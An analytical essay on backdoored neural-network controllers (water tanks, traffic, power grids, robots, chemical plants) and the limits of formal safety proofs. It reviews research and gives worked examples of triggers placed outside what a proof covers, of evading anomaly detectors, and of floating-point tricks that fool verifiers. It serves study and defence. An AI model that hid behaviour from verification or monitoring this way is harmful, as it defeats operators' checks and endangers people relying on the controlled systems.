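Without the trigger, the backdoored controller relieved congestion almost as well as the clean one. In the single-lane crash experiment, the reward for keeping traffic fast and smooth averaged 468.2 for the backdoored controller and 469.2 for the clean one. Wang and colleagues reported a largest loss of 1 per cent across their experiments. An earlier version of the work, *Watch your back* by Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), compared the two controllers over three 400-second intervals and found differences of less than 0.2 per cent.

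Nobody had proved that this controller never collides. Such a proof could have ruled out the crash attack but not the congestion attack, in which Wang and colleagues report no collision. The congestion attack delays the drivers behind, whom a two-car model like that of Teuber and colleagues leaves out.

Later backdoors have also made controllers fail at their tasks. *UNIDOOR* (2025) includes the MountainCar benchmark, in which a car must swing back and forth to gain enough energy to climb a hill. With the backdoor active, the car never reached the top within 10,000 steps. A specification that only required the car to stay on the track would not have ruled out this backdoor.

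### Energy, operating cost and product quality

In power networks the natural measure of harm is money. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, put a backdoor into a network that forecasts solar power and other local generation. The forecaster is not a controller, but an optimiser uses its forecasts to schedule batteries and purchases from the wider grid. In simulations on four test networks, triggered forecasts led to operating costs that were on average 18.5 per cent above the optimum, compared with 1.3 per cent for a clean forecaster. Voltage violations rose from 0.07 to 0.28 per cent, so some of the harm was outside the permitted envelope. An older attack, which aims only to make the forecast match a chosen wrong pattern, raised costs to 13.3 per cent above the optimum, so an attacker can evidently do more damage by optimising for the owner's losses.

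How much energy a controller can waste depends on how closely energy use is tied to the quantity in the specification. In the heated room, that quantity is temperature, and the two are closely tied. When it is 10 degrees outside, holding the room at 20 degrees takes one degree of heating per step. The envelope ends at 22 degrees and the weather can add 0.1, so a safe controller can aim no higher than 21.9 degrees, which takes 1.19 degrees of heating per step. A backdoor can therefore raise long-run energy use by at most 19 per cent.

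Larger buildings give a backdoor more freedom. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) describes two networks trained to heat and cool eight simulated zones, one of which was certified for a comfort band of 20 to 26 degrees. The certificate does not cover energy use. The certified network used 8,126 kilowatt-hours a year and the other used 6,034, though part of the difference went into better temperature control. The certificate also calls for caution, because it implies that temperatures starting in the band never leave it, yet at least one zone was outside the band in 15.4 per cent of the simulated steps. Several of its constants are also estimates from simulation data.

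The designers blocked one way to waste energy, which is heating and cooling at the same time. The heating set point can never exceed 23 degrees, and the cooling set point can never fall below it. Without such a restriction, a controller could use energy by making the two cancel each other out while the temperature stayed comfortable.

The largest increase in cost comes from the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers have used as a benchmark for decades. The plant shuts itself down when reactor pressure or temperature, or one of three liquid levels, reaches a fixed limit. *Identifying Vulnerabilities of Industrial Control Systems using Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimisation* (Tuptuk and Hailes, 2020) reports that 72 hours of normal operation cost about 8,208 dollars. Replacing the reactor pressure reading with the highest value seen in normal operation raised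 the cost to as much as 24,507 dollars, and none of 500 runs ended in a shutdown.

Tuptuk and Hailes falsified a sensor and left the controller intact. But a backdoored controller could send the same commands to the valves with every sensor working, so these shutdown limits permit a cost at least as high as the one they found. The limits do not cover product quality either. Falsifying the reading of the product's composition changed the cost by only about one per cent and never shut the plant down. Tuptuk and Hailes do not report what the plant then produced.

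### Less margin for the next fault

Some harm appears only when another part of the system fails. Suppose the tank's pump stops working while demand raises the level by 0.1 metres at every step. Under the honest controller, the level was at most 0.2 metres above the mark when the pump failed, so the tank overflows after 19 steps at the earliest. Under the offset backdoor, the level was between 1.5 and 1.9 metres above it, so the tank overflows after two to six steps. The proof does not distinguish these cases because its model does not include pump failures.

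Huang, Cárdenas and colleagues (2009), in *Understanding the physical and economic consequences of attacks on control systems*, observed this effect in a simulated reactor whose pressure has to stay below 3,000 kilopascals. Freezing the pressure signal during steady operation did very little, since the last reading was still about right. Falsifying the production rate alone did not make the reactor unsafe either. When they combined the frozen pressure signal with a production reading at half its true value, the controller fed in more material while the frozen signal hid the rise in pressure, which passed the limit fairly quickly. A backdoor could raise production in place of the false reading, and an ordinary sensor fault could freeze the pressure signal.

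In the power study, the outcome depends on how much spare flexibility the grid has. Chen and colleagues describe a case in which the backdoored forecaster overestimates solar output before an evening of fast car charging. If the operator can cut back charging at any moment, the result is extra cost and some unhappy drivers. If not, the optimiser finds no feasible schedule. The traffic attack also reduces a safety margin. Its braking trigger is designed for moments when the car behind is so close that it must brake hard to avoid a collision. The hard braking is permitted, but if the driver behind reacts late, the attack could cause a collision, which is forbidden.

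### Is such harm minor, or would someone notice it?

Sometimes the harm is minor. The extra 19 per cent in the heated room is a nuisance, and the calculation shows that it cannot get worse. Operators may also notice a large effect quickly if they record the right quantity and it normally varies little. In 1,000 undisturbed runs by Tuptuk and Hailes, the highest operating cost was ten dollars above the average, so anyone comparing costs would spot a threefold rise. In one of the attacks by Huang and colleagues, the pressure took about 20 hours to reach a dangerous level, which they consider long enough for operators to step in.

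The attacker decides how strong the backdoor's effect is and how long it lasts. *A Dynamic Games Approach to Proactive Defense Strategies against Advanced Persistent Threats* (2019) assumes an attacker on the Tennessee Eastman plant who avoids causing a shutdown, because it would reveal the attack and prompt a repair. Lowering the plant's efficiency for a long time serves this attacker better. *Bridging Both Worlds in Semantics and Time* (2023) studies the reported 2021 attack on chemical dosing at the Oldsmar waterworks. An existing detector raised the alarm when the process crossed a fixed threshold, but an attacker who stayed just below it could do the same damage over a longer time.

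Lowering the alarm threshold causes false alarms. Tuptuk and Hailes set their thresholds so that normal operation would rarely trigger an alarm, and for two of their four detection methods this meant raising one only after about 99 of 100 successive readings looked anomalous. Chen and colleagues tested two anomaly detectors on their poisoned data, and both did about as well as guessing. Even when people notice an effect, they may not be able to identify its cause. For example, stop-and-go waves travel away from the car that started them and look like any other traffic jam to the drivers stuck in them.

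The harm also depends on how many controllers share the trigger. For example, a hundred thousand homes on the same heating network might have controllers with a backdoor that responds to a date. Keeping a room at 20 degrees takes one degree of heating every ten minutes, while raising it to 21.9 degrees in that time takes 2.9. If the heaters are strong enough, total demand for heating almost triples at once when the backdoor raises the target in every home, even though every room stays between 18 and 22 degrees. A specification for one room doesn't rule this out because it has no variable for total demand.

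### Why filtering actions at run time does not help

As in the tank example, a safety filter changes nothing about a controller that already has a proof for the same envelope. The worst permitted harm, H(φ), also stays the same, because the filter forces controllers to choose from A(x), and H(φ) is already the maximum harm over all controllers that do so.

A somewhat stricter filter may make no difference either. Suppose the tank's filter uses the barrier function h(x) = 4 − x² and requires h to keep at least half its value at each step (α = 0.5 in the barrier condition). This limits how fast the level may approach the edge of the envelope, but every action of the offset backdoor, from any level in the envelope, still passes.

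A filter is useful when there is no proof, or when someone may have altered the network since the proof, because it enforces the envelope on whatever the network outputs. To reduce the harm a proven controller can do, the filter would have to enforce something the proof does not guarantee, such as a limit on total pump action per hour. That would be a new specification, and it could reject controllers that have no backdoor, just as a narrower envelope can.

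Enforcing a safety limit can even cause the harm. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues made the production reading drop to zero, so one control loop increased the flow of raw material into the reactor. The pressure rose, and a second loop opened the purge valve in response. This counteracted the rise in pressure but also threw away reactants, which raised the operating cost.

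## How can a trigger lie outside what was analysed?

The limit H(φ) on a backdoor's harm applies only while the proof's assumptions hold. If the plant enters a state or the network receives an input that the proof does not cover, the controller can do anything the actuators allow, including violating the verified property. An attacker who wants to do more harm than the specification permits therefore has a reason to choose a trigger that the proof does not cover.

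A closed-loop proof covers every start in the initial set, every step up to the horizon and every disturbance in a stated range. It also rests on the unstated assumption that the controller reads the true state. A trigger can lie outside any of those three limits or violate that assumption.

### Starting outside the initial set

Suppose the tank's engineer proves safety only for starts within one metre of the mark. In that range the honest controller halves the deviation and demand adds at most 0.1 metres, so the next level is within 0.6 metres of the mark. The level therefore never leaves the range |x| ≤ 1, and the proof holds for any length of time.

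A backdoored controller can behave identically in that range and apply u = +0.5 whenever the level is more than 1.2 metres above the mark. Three neurons are enough:

π(x) = 0.5 − 0.5·max(0, x + 1) + 5.5·max(0, x − 1) − 5·max(0, x − 1.2).

For |x| ≤ 1, the second and third neurons receive inputs of zero or less, so they output zero. A verifier correctly drops them, which leaves −0.5x, the controller without the backdoor.

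If the tank restarts at 1.3 metres, the level is between 1.7 and 1.9 metres after one step and at least 2.1 after two, which is over the limit of 2 whatever the demand. A controller without the backdoor would have brought the level down to 0.9 metres or less in one step. Such a restart can happen without anyone touching the controller. If the pump loses power while demand raises the level by 0.1 metres per step, the level climbs from 0.2 to 1.3 metres in eleven steps.

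The initial sets used in practice can be much narrower than the range in which a plant operates. The ARCH benchmarks are meant for comparing tools, not for certifying products, but they show what current proofs cover. The table uses Manzanas Lopez and colleagues' definitions of two of these benchmarks.

| | Pole-balancing cart | Spacecraft docking |
|---|---|---|
| Start | up to 0.1 m from the middle of the rail | 99 to 150 m from the other craft |
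| Range in use | up to 0.5 m from the middle | from there down to contact |
| Period that the specification covers | from 8 to 10 s after the start | the first 40 s |
| Period in use | as long as the cart has to balance the pole | at least 340 s from the nearest start |

The cart's initial set covers a fifth of the rail, and the smaller set on which CORA succeeds covers 8 per cent. The pole starts within about six degrees of upright, although it can swing through a full circle. The analysis would probably never cover a trigger 30 centimetres from the middle of the rail.

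For the docking craft, the last figure in the table follows from the specification, which caps the speed at 0.2 + 2n·d metres per second at a distance of d metres, with n = 0.001027. A craft that always moves at the cap needs ln(1 + 2n·99/0.2)/(2n), or about 340 seconds, to cover 99 metres. After 40 seconds it is still at least 83 metres away. No tool has verified the full benchmark, but JuliaReach verified a version with half the range of initial speeds in 2025. Even a complete proof would not cover a trigger in the last 80 metres, where a collision could happen.

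### Later steps and larger disturbances

A backdoor can also activate after the proof's horizon. Suppose the tank's controller receives a count of the steps since the last service, and a proof covers the first 50. If the trigger is step 1,000, the backdoor stays inactive throughout the analysis. An invariance proof closes this gap if it covers every value of the count. A controller with internal memory can count steps itself, so the engineer must also treat that memory as part of the state.

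A specification can also leave a gap at the beginning. The cart's specification applies only from the eighth second, by which time the pole must be upright and the cart in the middle of the rail. Until then, the controller may shake the cart in any way, provided that the cart and pole settle in time.

A disturbance larger than the analysis permitted can also take the system outside the analysed range. Suppose a large customer stops drawing water, and the level rises by 0.6 metres per step before the pump acts, which is six times the permitted disturbance. Starting from the mark, the level reaches 0.6, 0.9 and then 1.05 metres above it with either controller. One step later it is at 1.15 metres under the honest controller and 1.4 metres under the backdoored one, whose extra neurons have begun to act. When demand returns to normal, the honest controller brings the level down, but the backdoored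 one overflows the tank within two steps.

The engineer could have allowed for larger disturbances. The proof for |x| ≤ 1 works for any disturbance up to 0.5 metres, since half a metre of remaining deviation plus half a metre of disturbance is one metre. But no proof can cover a disturbance of 0.6 metres at every step, because the pump can move the level by only 0.5 metres and the tank would overflow under any controller. A specification that includes such surges has to limit how often they occur.

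In the unicycle benchmark, the disturbance to the car's acceleration never exceeds 0.0001. In the cruise-control benchmark, the main uncertainty on a real road would be the behaviour of the car ahead, but the benchmark gives that car a constant braking command. The equations imply that it is still moving at about 23 in the benchmark's units when the five seconds end. The proof doesn't cover cases where the car ahead brakes harder, accelerates or is in a slow-moving queue. In the ring-road experiment, the attacker drove the car ahead.

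### Measurements that no normal state produces

Proofs usually write the controller as π(x), as if the network received the state, but real controllers receive measurements. Suppose the tank has two level gauges and the honest controller uses the average of their readings. An engineer who replaces both readings with x assumes that the gauges always agree. A backdoor that applies u = +0.5 when the readings differ by more than 0.2 metres then never activates in the model the proof analyses, even if the initial set is the whole envelope.

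The engineer can fix this by letting each reading differ from the true level by up to E metres. With E = 0.15, the gauges can disagree by up to 0.3 metres, which includes the trigger. The honest controller still keeps the level within 2 metres of the mark, as it would for any E up to 1.8. However, the long-run accuracy the engineer can prove worsens from 0.2 metres to 0.2 + E metres.

E also cannot grow without limit. If the gauges could read anything, they might give the same readings in a tank that is two metres too full and one that is two metres too empty. The pump would need to lower the level in the first and raise it in the second, so no controller would be safe. By contrast, the proof in the earlier example could let the water temperature vary freely because the controller did not need it to keep the tank safe.

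*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) defines an attack so that triggered observations are separate from normal ones. S is the set of observations that occur in normal operation, which is a subset of everything the sensor could report (for a lidar, all possible scans). A trigger function δ turns a normal observation s into a triggered one, δ(s), and the definition requires that δ(s) is never in S. This helps the attacker, because a network cannot respond in two different ways to the same input. It also means that an analysis "for every s in S" never feeds the network a triggered observation.

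In this threat model, the attacker develops and releases a simulator. The victim uses it to train a controller for a task that the attacker does not know. The victim computes the rewards separately, so the attacker can neither read nor change them. The attacker controls only what the simulator returns and how it carries out the controller's actions. The physics stays accurate, so the trained controller can work on a real machine.

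Rathbun and colleagues consider tasks in which acting at random is never optimal. They prove that any controller that is optimal in the malicious simulator takes the attacker's chosen action in every triggered state and is also optimal for the victim's original task. Measuring the controller's normal performance would therefore not expose the backdoor.

Trained networks are not exactly optimal, but they came close in the experiments. On three robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, 92 to 98.5 per cent of triggered actions were close to the attacker's target. On four Atari games, 97.6 to 99.9 per cent matched it. Without the trigger, backdoored controllers scored 6 per cent below clean ones on one MuJoCo task and 11 per cent above on another, differences about as large as the spread of the results. Two older attacks did much worse on the MuJoCo tasks even though they had access to the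 rewards, but Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them to continuous actions themselves, so the comparison may understate what those attacks could do.

They also moved two controllers from simulation to real robots that steer by depth camera. Without the trigger, a small Turtlebot crossed an intersection without hitting another robot. With the trigger in view, the Turtlebot accelerated and crashed, and a Fetch robot turned sharply, crashed and dropped the ball it was carrying to a table. To their knowledge, nobody had transferred a backdoor from reinforcement learning to robot hardware before. The Turtlebot speed records come from two runs, so they are better evidence that the transfer can work than of how often it does.

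The sensor determines how hard it is to include these triggers in a proof. In the MuJoCo tests, the trigger was an extra flag attached to the state, so a proof could cover it by allowing both values of the flag. In the Atari tests, it was a small checkerboard in one corner of the screen. A proof could cover it by letting those pixels vary, but an analyst who didn't know the trigger would have to cover every pattern in every patch of the screen. For the robots, the analyst would need a model that computes a depth image from the robot's position and surroundings, and would have to think of including the trigger object in the scene.

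Defences that learn what clean observations look like, such as state sanitisation, also have a problem here, since they would learn from data produced by the attacker's simulator. Rathbun and colleagues recommend open-source or in-house simulators, whose code users can inspect, but don't consider inspection infallible.

In PNAct, a backdoor attack on reinforcement learning with safety constraints, the trigger is five vases arranged in a cross. Guo and colleagues trained three kinds of simulated robot to reach a goal while avoiding eight hazards, in a space where the vases normally stand at random positions. The safety constraint limits the cost of entering hazards to an average of 25 per episode. Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of robot, training algorithm and poisoning frequency. They reported that the average cost met the limit without the trigger in 44 combinations and exceeded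 it with the trigger in 41. In one combination, the trigger raised the cost from 22.9 to 55.2 but also raised the reward for reaching the goal from 21.0 to 24.3, so the reward alone would not have revealed the violation.

Guo and colleagues define triggered states as outside the normal ones, but five vases can physically form a cross. A proof over all layouts would include this one, but an estimate from random layouts will almost never include it. These experiments constrained only the average cost over episodes. In the combination with an average cost of 22.9, the standard deviation was 20, so some episodes must have exceeded the limit without any trigger.

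### A trigger region at a charging station

A trigger can also be a place. *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Younesi, Lucia and Youssef, 2026) simulates a two-wheeled robot that patrols a shop to check the stock and drives to a charging station when it needs power. The robot's network takes its position, heading and destination as inputs and outputs the wheel speeds. The assumed attacker adds a second, smaller network to the robot's software after training, for example through a remote update. This network multiplies both wheel speeds by a factor that is meant to be 1 except in a 20 cm by 20 cm square centred on the charging station.

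In the first scenario the factor drops to 0 inside the square, and the robot stopped about nine centimetres short of the charging point. In the second it rises to 10, which made the robot surge forward. Inside the square, the factor's average change was 90 per cent of its full range in the first scenario and 92.5 per cent in the second. Outside the square, it was 1.1 and 3.4 per cent. The factor ranges from 1 to 10 in the second scenario, so 3.4 per cent is an average deviation of about 0.3, which someone carefully testing the wheel speeds might notice.

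A proof of the original network does not cover the added one. If the engineer analyses both together, the result depends on where the analysis goes and what it checks:

- A reachability proof that covers the patrol but ends before the robot drives to the charger never enters the square.
- A proof of collision avoidance that follows the robot to the charger does enter it, but accepts the first scenario, because a robot standing still hits nothing. It would reject the second if the surge takes the robot into an obstacle in the model.
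- A specification that requires the robot to arrive within five centimetres of the charging point would reject the first scenario, and a speed limit could reject the second.
- A Lyapunov proof may leave out a small neighbourhood of the set point, as the tutorial on α,β-CROWN does in continuous time. Here the set point is the charging point, and a neighbourhood with a radius of 15 centimetres contains the whole square. The stopped robot satisfies a theorem which requires only that it enter this neighbourhood.

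Ordinary testing would activate the backdoor if it included one complete charging trip, because the robot visits the square whenever it recharges. Younesi and colleagues expect people to mistake the result for a malfunction.

### What a larger initial set costs

The most direct remedy is to prove the specification from more starting states. For the three-neuron tank controller, a proof attempt from |x| ≤ 2 fails because at 1.5 metres the pump adds another 0.5 and demand may add 0.1, so the level can reach 2.1 metres. The engineer can find this without suspecting a backdoor.

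The tank is an easy case because the honest controller works from anywhere in the envelope. In general, larger sets make a verifier's bounds looser. For a neuron max(0, z) whose input ranges from −r to r, the upper line that α,β-CROWN uses is too high by r/2 at z = 0, so the error grows in proportion to the range. With a wider range, more neurons also switch between on and off within the set. Nonlinear plants add their own errors. Two parallel lines that enclose x² over an interval of width d must be d²/4 apart, so doubling the width quadruples this error. The loop carries these errors into the next step, where the set is even wider.

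Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes tightens the bounds, but the number of boxes grows quickly with the number of state variables. CROWN-Reach took 58 minutes to verify the quadrotor, with the initial set cut into 1,024 boxes. Doubling the set's width in each of the six dimensions it spans would require 64 times as many boxes of the same size. If the time grew in proportion, the proof would take about 62 hours. It would still cover only flights that start with the quadrotor level and not rotating, because the other six state variables start at exactly zero.

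A larger initial set may also make the specification false for controllers with no backdoor. In the competition, a network flying a simulated aircraft and another balancing a double pendulum already violate their specifications from the extreme corner of the prescribed set, within seven and eighteen control periods respectively. The cause may be poor training rather than a planted trigger, but either is a reason not to use the controller there.

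### Working backwards from the unsafe states

Backward reachability starts from the unsafe states and calculates which states lead to them. For the backdoored tank controller, a level above 1.4 metres may lead to overflow in one step, a level above about 1.13 metres within two, and a level above 1.09 metres within three. The boundary approaches 1.08 metres as the number of steps grows. For the honest controller, no level inside the envelope leads outside it, so the calculation ends after one step. The analysis therefore finds the trigger region without anyone having to guess that the tank might restart there.

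For nonlinear plants the calculation is much harder, because it has to trace a set of actions back through the network to the inputs that could have produced them. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) start from an operating domain, a region in which they expect the plant to remain. They compute a box around all states in this domain from which some permitted disturbance may take the plant to the unsafe set. Then they repeat the calculation with the box as the new domain. Each smaller domain gives tighter bounds and usually a smaller box.

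In a test on a six-variable model of an aircraft's attitude, with a medium-sized network, the refined calculation took about 18 minutes to work back five steps from the unsafe set. An older method took 32 minutes and produced a box almost 3,000 times larger. The refined box is still an over-approximation, so an analyst looking for triggers could get false alarms from a controller with no backdoor.

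FABRIC combines forward steps from the initial set with backward steps from the unsafe set, and shows that the resulting sets do not meet. This speeds up some proofs. For the largest unicycle network, proving the avoid property took about 7 minutes, compared with 49 minutes for forward analysis alone. For the same property on an easy benchmark, a cart attached to a spring, FABRIC was about three times slower. But the result covers only the chosen initial set. To learn about other starting states, the engineer has to look at the backward sets by themselves, and these take a lot of computation to extend. Akinwande and colleagues used only 3 backward steps out of 50 for the unicycle and 2 out of 10 for the aircraft, because a backward step generally takes more computation than a forward one.

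Backward analysis also misses a trigger that lies outside the operating domain, or one from which the plant takes more steps to become unsafe than the analysis computed. If the backdoor does harm while the plant stays inside the envelope, there is no unsafe state to work back from.

### Treating the trigger region as a target

Backward reachability can also start from the trigger instead of the damage. In *Physical Backdoor Trigger Activation of Autonomous Vehicle using Reachability Analysis*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) studied the ring-road experiment from the attacker's perspective. For the crash attack, they asked from which traffic states the attacker, driving the car ahead, could produce the triggering combination of speeds and distance.

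The researchers had no formula for the learned controller's behaviour, so they fitted a linear model to simulated traffic and used it to compute the states from which the trigger could be reached within various time limits. They then picked 1,000 of these states at random and applied the computed manoeuvres in the simulator. More than 99 per cent of the runs reached the trigger. One ten-second manoeuvre required only slight initial braking, at 0.07 metres per second squared, and then nearly constant speed, which other drivers would hardly notice.

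Li and colleagues suggested using the same calculation for defence, by training a controller to keep the traffic in states from which nobody can reach the trigger. This defence needs a guarantee that the trigger is unreachable from every state outside the sets computed as able to reach it. Their test did not establish this, because they drew all the starting states from inside those sets and showed only that the trigger was reachable from nearly all of them. An approximate model fitted to data does not provide the guarantee either. The defender would also have to know the trigger.

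Without this knowledge, the defender can still treat everything outside the analysed set as the target and ask what it would take to drive the plant there. For the tank analysed from |x| ≤ 1, no disturbance of 0.5 metres or less per step can do it, so an attacker needs a larger surge or a restart outside the range. The owner can guard against both by switching to a simple backup controller whenever the level leaves the analysed range, much as Teuber and colleagues propose emergency braking at very small gaps. The backup controller then has to be safe where the first one was not analysed. Switching would not help against triggers in the measurements, since the level can be normal when the gauges disagree.

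### Triggers made of ordinary states

Some triggers lie inside any reasonable boundary. Suppose the tank's controller applies u = +0.5 whenever the level is between 0.50 and 0.51 metres. This range is well inside the envelope, and a proof from |x| ≤ 2 covers it. The pump raises the level to at most 1.11 metres, including the effect of demand, and the controller then brings it down again. The safety specification permits this, so enlarging the initial set, the horizon or the disturbance range would not make the proof fail. A controller with memory could instead respond to a particular sequence of individually unremarkable levels.

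The ring-road triggers are ordinary in the same way. In one example from Li and colleagues, the automated car was travelling at about 4 metres per second, and the car 2.2 metres ahead of it at about 2 metres per second, which can happen in any queue. No analysis of city driving could reasonably leave such states out. An attempt to prove collision avoidance that included them would fail for a controller with the crash backdoor, but not for one with the congestion backdoor, whose triggers are also ordinary speeds and distances.

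## Can the proof be right about the model and wrong about the deployed controller?

A closed-loop proof is about a network that calculates with real numbers and a set of equations for the plant. The deployed system is a program on a processor, connected to a machine that follows those equations only roughly. If the program or the machine departs too far from its mathematical version, the theorem can be false of the deployed system. If it is false, the limit H(φ) on harm no longer applies. The backdoors in the earlier sections worked even though the proved statement was true of the installed controller, because the statement permitted the harm or did not cover the trigger.

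Suppose the tank's controller computes u = −0.5x on the workstation where the engineer tests it, but u = +0.5 on the processor attached to the pump. The proof that the level stays within two metres of the mark is correct for the network as written, but the real tank, starting at the mark, overflows within six steps whatever the demand.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers usually calculate in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of leading digits. On a machine that keeps three digits, the same sum can have two results:

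(1000 + 4) − 1000 = 1000 − 1000 = 0

(1000 − 1000) + 4 = 0 + 4 = 4

In the first line, the machine rounds 1004 to 1000 and loses the 4. The common 32-bit format keeps about seven decimal digits and the 64-bit format about sixteen, so in those formats the numbers must differ more in size for this to happen.

Each neuron adds up many products, often in no fixed order. The order depends on the hardware, the memory size, the numerical libraries and the batch size (the number of inputs the network processes together), as Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) explain in *No Soundness in the Real World*. On parallel hardware, it can vary from run to run.

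The difference between exact and floating-point arithmetic hardly matters in a network trained in good faith. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) examined an earlier certifier, a program that proves that no image within a given distance of a test image receives a different label. The certifier uses exact arithmetic, and its code is formally verified. Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers, but only at distances of about two millionths or less. At the distances normally used for these classifiers (0.141 to 0.3), a search found no false certificate for any test image. In the tank, an error of a millionth of a metre in the pump's action would be negligible compared with the 0.4 metre margin in the honest controller's safety proof.

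An attacker who chooses the weights can make rounding errors much larger. Murray altered some parameters of the same classifiers, which made rounding errors about a million times larger but barely changed the exact outputs. The altered digit classifier still recognised 98.33 per cent of test images, compared with 98.40 before, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000. The search refuted 24 of those approvals. For a classifier of small colour photographs, it refuted 370 approvals, or 7.9 per cent. These counts are lower bounds, since the search can miss cases.

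### Planted behaviour that verifiers missed

*Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) presented inputs for which the guarantees of two verifiers were false. *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) showed that someone could use such numerical errors to hide a backdoor. The paper tested MIPVerify, a "complete" verifier, which in theory can decide every question of the kind it handles. MIPVerify turns each question into an optimisation problem for a general-purpose solver.

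Zombori and colleagues added a backdoor to a network that reads handwritten digits. A slight change to one pixel made the network output the next digit up. The change was well within the range that the verifier MIPVerify had to check, so MIPVerify should have found that an attacker could cause an error on every image. It reported that an attacker could do so on only 4.38 per cent of images, the same as for the network without the backdoor. MIPVerify also failed on small test networks built on the same principle, with all three solvers the researchers tried.

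This backdoor was also present in the exact, real-number network. MIPVerify missed it because of rounding errors in the solver, so the proof was wrong even about the model. A verifier can avoid such errors by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. When Szász and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack on a range of verifiers, five of the eight set-ups that could run it found the backdoor.

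Their own attack works even when the verifier makes no such error. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if its bounds contain every output the deployed network can produce, given the precision and orders of addition possible in deployment. They prove that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness. If the deployed network may add in any order, a verifier that follows one order with careful outward rounding can still compute an interval that excludes a possible result. Switching the verifier to exact arithmetic does not help, because the deployed network does not use it.

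An attacker can therefore make hidden behaviour depend on features of the execution environment. Szász and colleagues planted such behaviour in a digit classifier, whose accuracy fell from 98.11 to 0.11 per cent wherever the behaviour appeared. They tested the order-dependent versions in eight environments, combining two software libraries, two kinds of processor and two batch sizes. They then ran eight verifiers in ten set-ups on the first 100 test images. One was β-CROWN, part of α,β-CROWN.

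| What the hidden behaviour depends on | Where it appeared | Set-ups that missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | at the precision chosen for the attack | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easiest version to detect | 5 of 8 environments | none |
| Order of addition, harder version | 1 of 8 environments | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest version | none of the 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest version, the same network on the same graphics processor and library was almost always wrong when it received one image at a time, but behaved normally when it received ten. The hardest version fooled every verifier but never became active in the environments tested. The precision attack is more worrying because it also fooled every verifier, and someone can activate it just by running the network at a different precision from the one used for verification.

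These experiments all used image classifiers, and none involved a closed loop. However, learned controllers compute the same kinds of sums, and Murray lists α,β-CROWN and CORA, a tool in the ARCH competition, among those that assume the network they verify uses real arithmetic.

An attacker also has to know where the controller will run, and a supplier often knows this. If the behaviour depends only on the environment, it is always active on the target processor, and an ordinary test on that processor would reveal it. The attacker could avoid this by making the behaviour require a rare input as well.

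### Defences and what they cost

Zombori and colleagues propose adding random noise to every weight, as little as one part in a billion. The noise did not change the original network's accuracy or verification result. In the backdoored network, it permanently disabled the backdoor about half the time. In one case where the backdoor survived, MIPVerify now found it for 98.3 per cent of test images. The main drawback is having to either repeat the verification with fresh noise or certify and install the perturbed network in place of the original. They propose this defence only against their own attack, and expect that other attacks are possible.

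Szász and colleagues don't offer a practically sound verifier, but they describe conditions under which one could exist. If the deployment always uses the same precision, rounding and order of addition, a verifier that follows them exactly gives valid bounds. The proof then holds only for that implementation, so a library update can invalidate it. *TAO* (2025), a protocol for checking neural network computations, reports that removing such variation has a "non-trivial performance and engineering cost". This overhead should be lower for small controllers such as those in the ARCH competition, which a single processor core can evaluate in a fixed order. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, which stores numbers as whole multiples of a small unit, so adding them in any order gives the same sum unless there is an overflow.

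Murray's own certifier is a partial answer to the 2025 result. It uses a standard bound on the rounding error of a sum of n products of weights wᵢ and inputs zᵢ. Apart from a tiny term for numbers very close to zero, the error is at most

((1 + 2⁻²⁴)ⁿ − 1) · (|w₁z₁| + … + |wₙzₙ|)

in 32-bit arithmetic, whatever the order of addition. For 64 products the first factor is about 0.000004. Since the bound grows with the size of the terms and not with the size of their sum, a network in which rounding has been made to matter also has a large bound. The certifier carries the bound through the layers and requires that much extra margin before it approves an image.

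The method rejected every false certificate that Murray had found, and approved nothing at the normal distances for the altered networks. For the unaltered digit classifier, the share of approved images fell only from 95.74 to 95.50 per cent. For the photograph classifier, it fell from 46.12 to 18.90 per cent, though comparing each run with a 64-bit run raised it to 32.95 per cent. The method approves nothing in 16-bit arithmetic.

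The certifier covers every order of addition, but only for fully connected networks and a number format declared in advance. It assumes that the processor rounds each operation separately, so it does not cover fused operations or many specialised chips. It also certifies labels rather than trajectories. A closed-loop tool could use the same idea. If rounding changes the tank's pump action by at most e, the engineer can prove the specification for disturbances up to 0.1 + e.

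One could instead verify the code that runs on the processor. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known answers. On average, the tools gave the right answer in 11 per cent of cases and the wrong answer in 3 per cent, and they could not reliably check more than one layer at a time.

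Besides rounding, exporting a network to a file can make the verified version differ from the running one. Most verifiers read the network from a file in the ONNX exchange format. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) reports that this format has no formal semantics, although a working group is preparing a stricter version for safety-related systems. Some export tools record the operations of a single run. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) warns that such a recording can miss control flow, so a branch that the run did not take may never be checked. TorchLean avoids the export by defining the network inside a proof assistant, where execution and proof share one definition with explicit 32-bit arithmetic. The proof does not cover code for graphics processors, which is left as a stated assumption.

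### When the real plant differs from its model

Even if the network runs exactly as analysed, the plant may not behave like f. A disturbance bound can account for some of the difference. Let g(x, u) be the plant's real next state after action u in state x. Suppose that for every x in the envelope and every action u the actuator can deliver, there is a w in W with g(x, u) = f(x, u, w). Then every real trajectory from the initial set is also a trajectory of the model, and the theorem holds for the real plant, whether or not the controller has a backdoor.

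Suppose the tank's pump is 10 per cent stronger than its data sheet states. Its action is at most 0.5 metres, so the error is at most 0.05 metres. If the uneven demand adds at most another 0.05 metres, the total stays within the permitted 0.1 metres and the proof holds.

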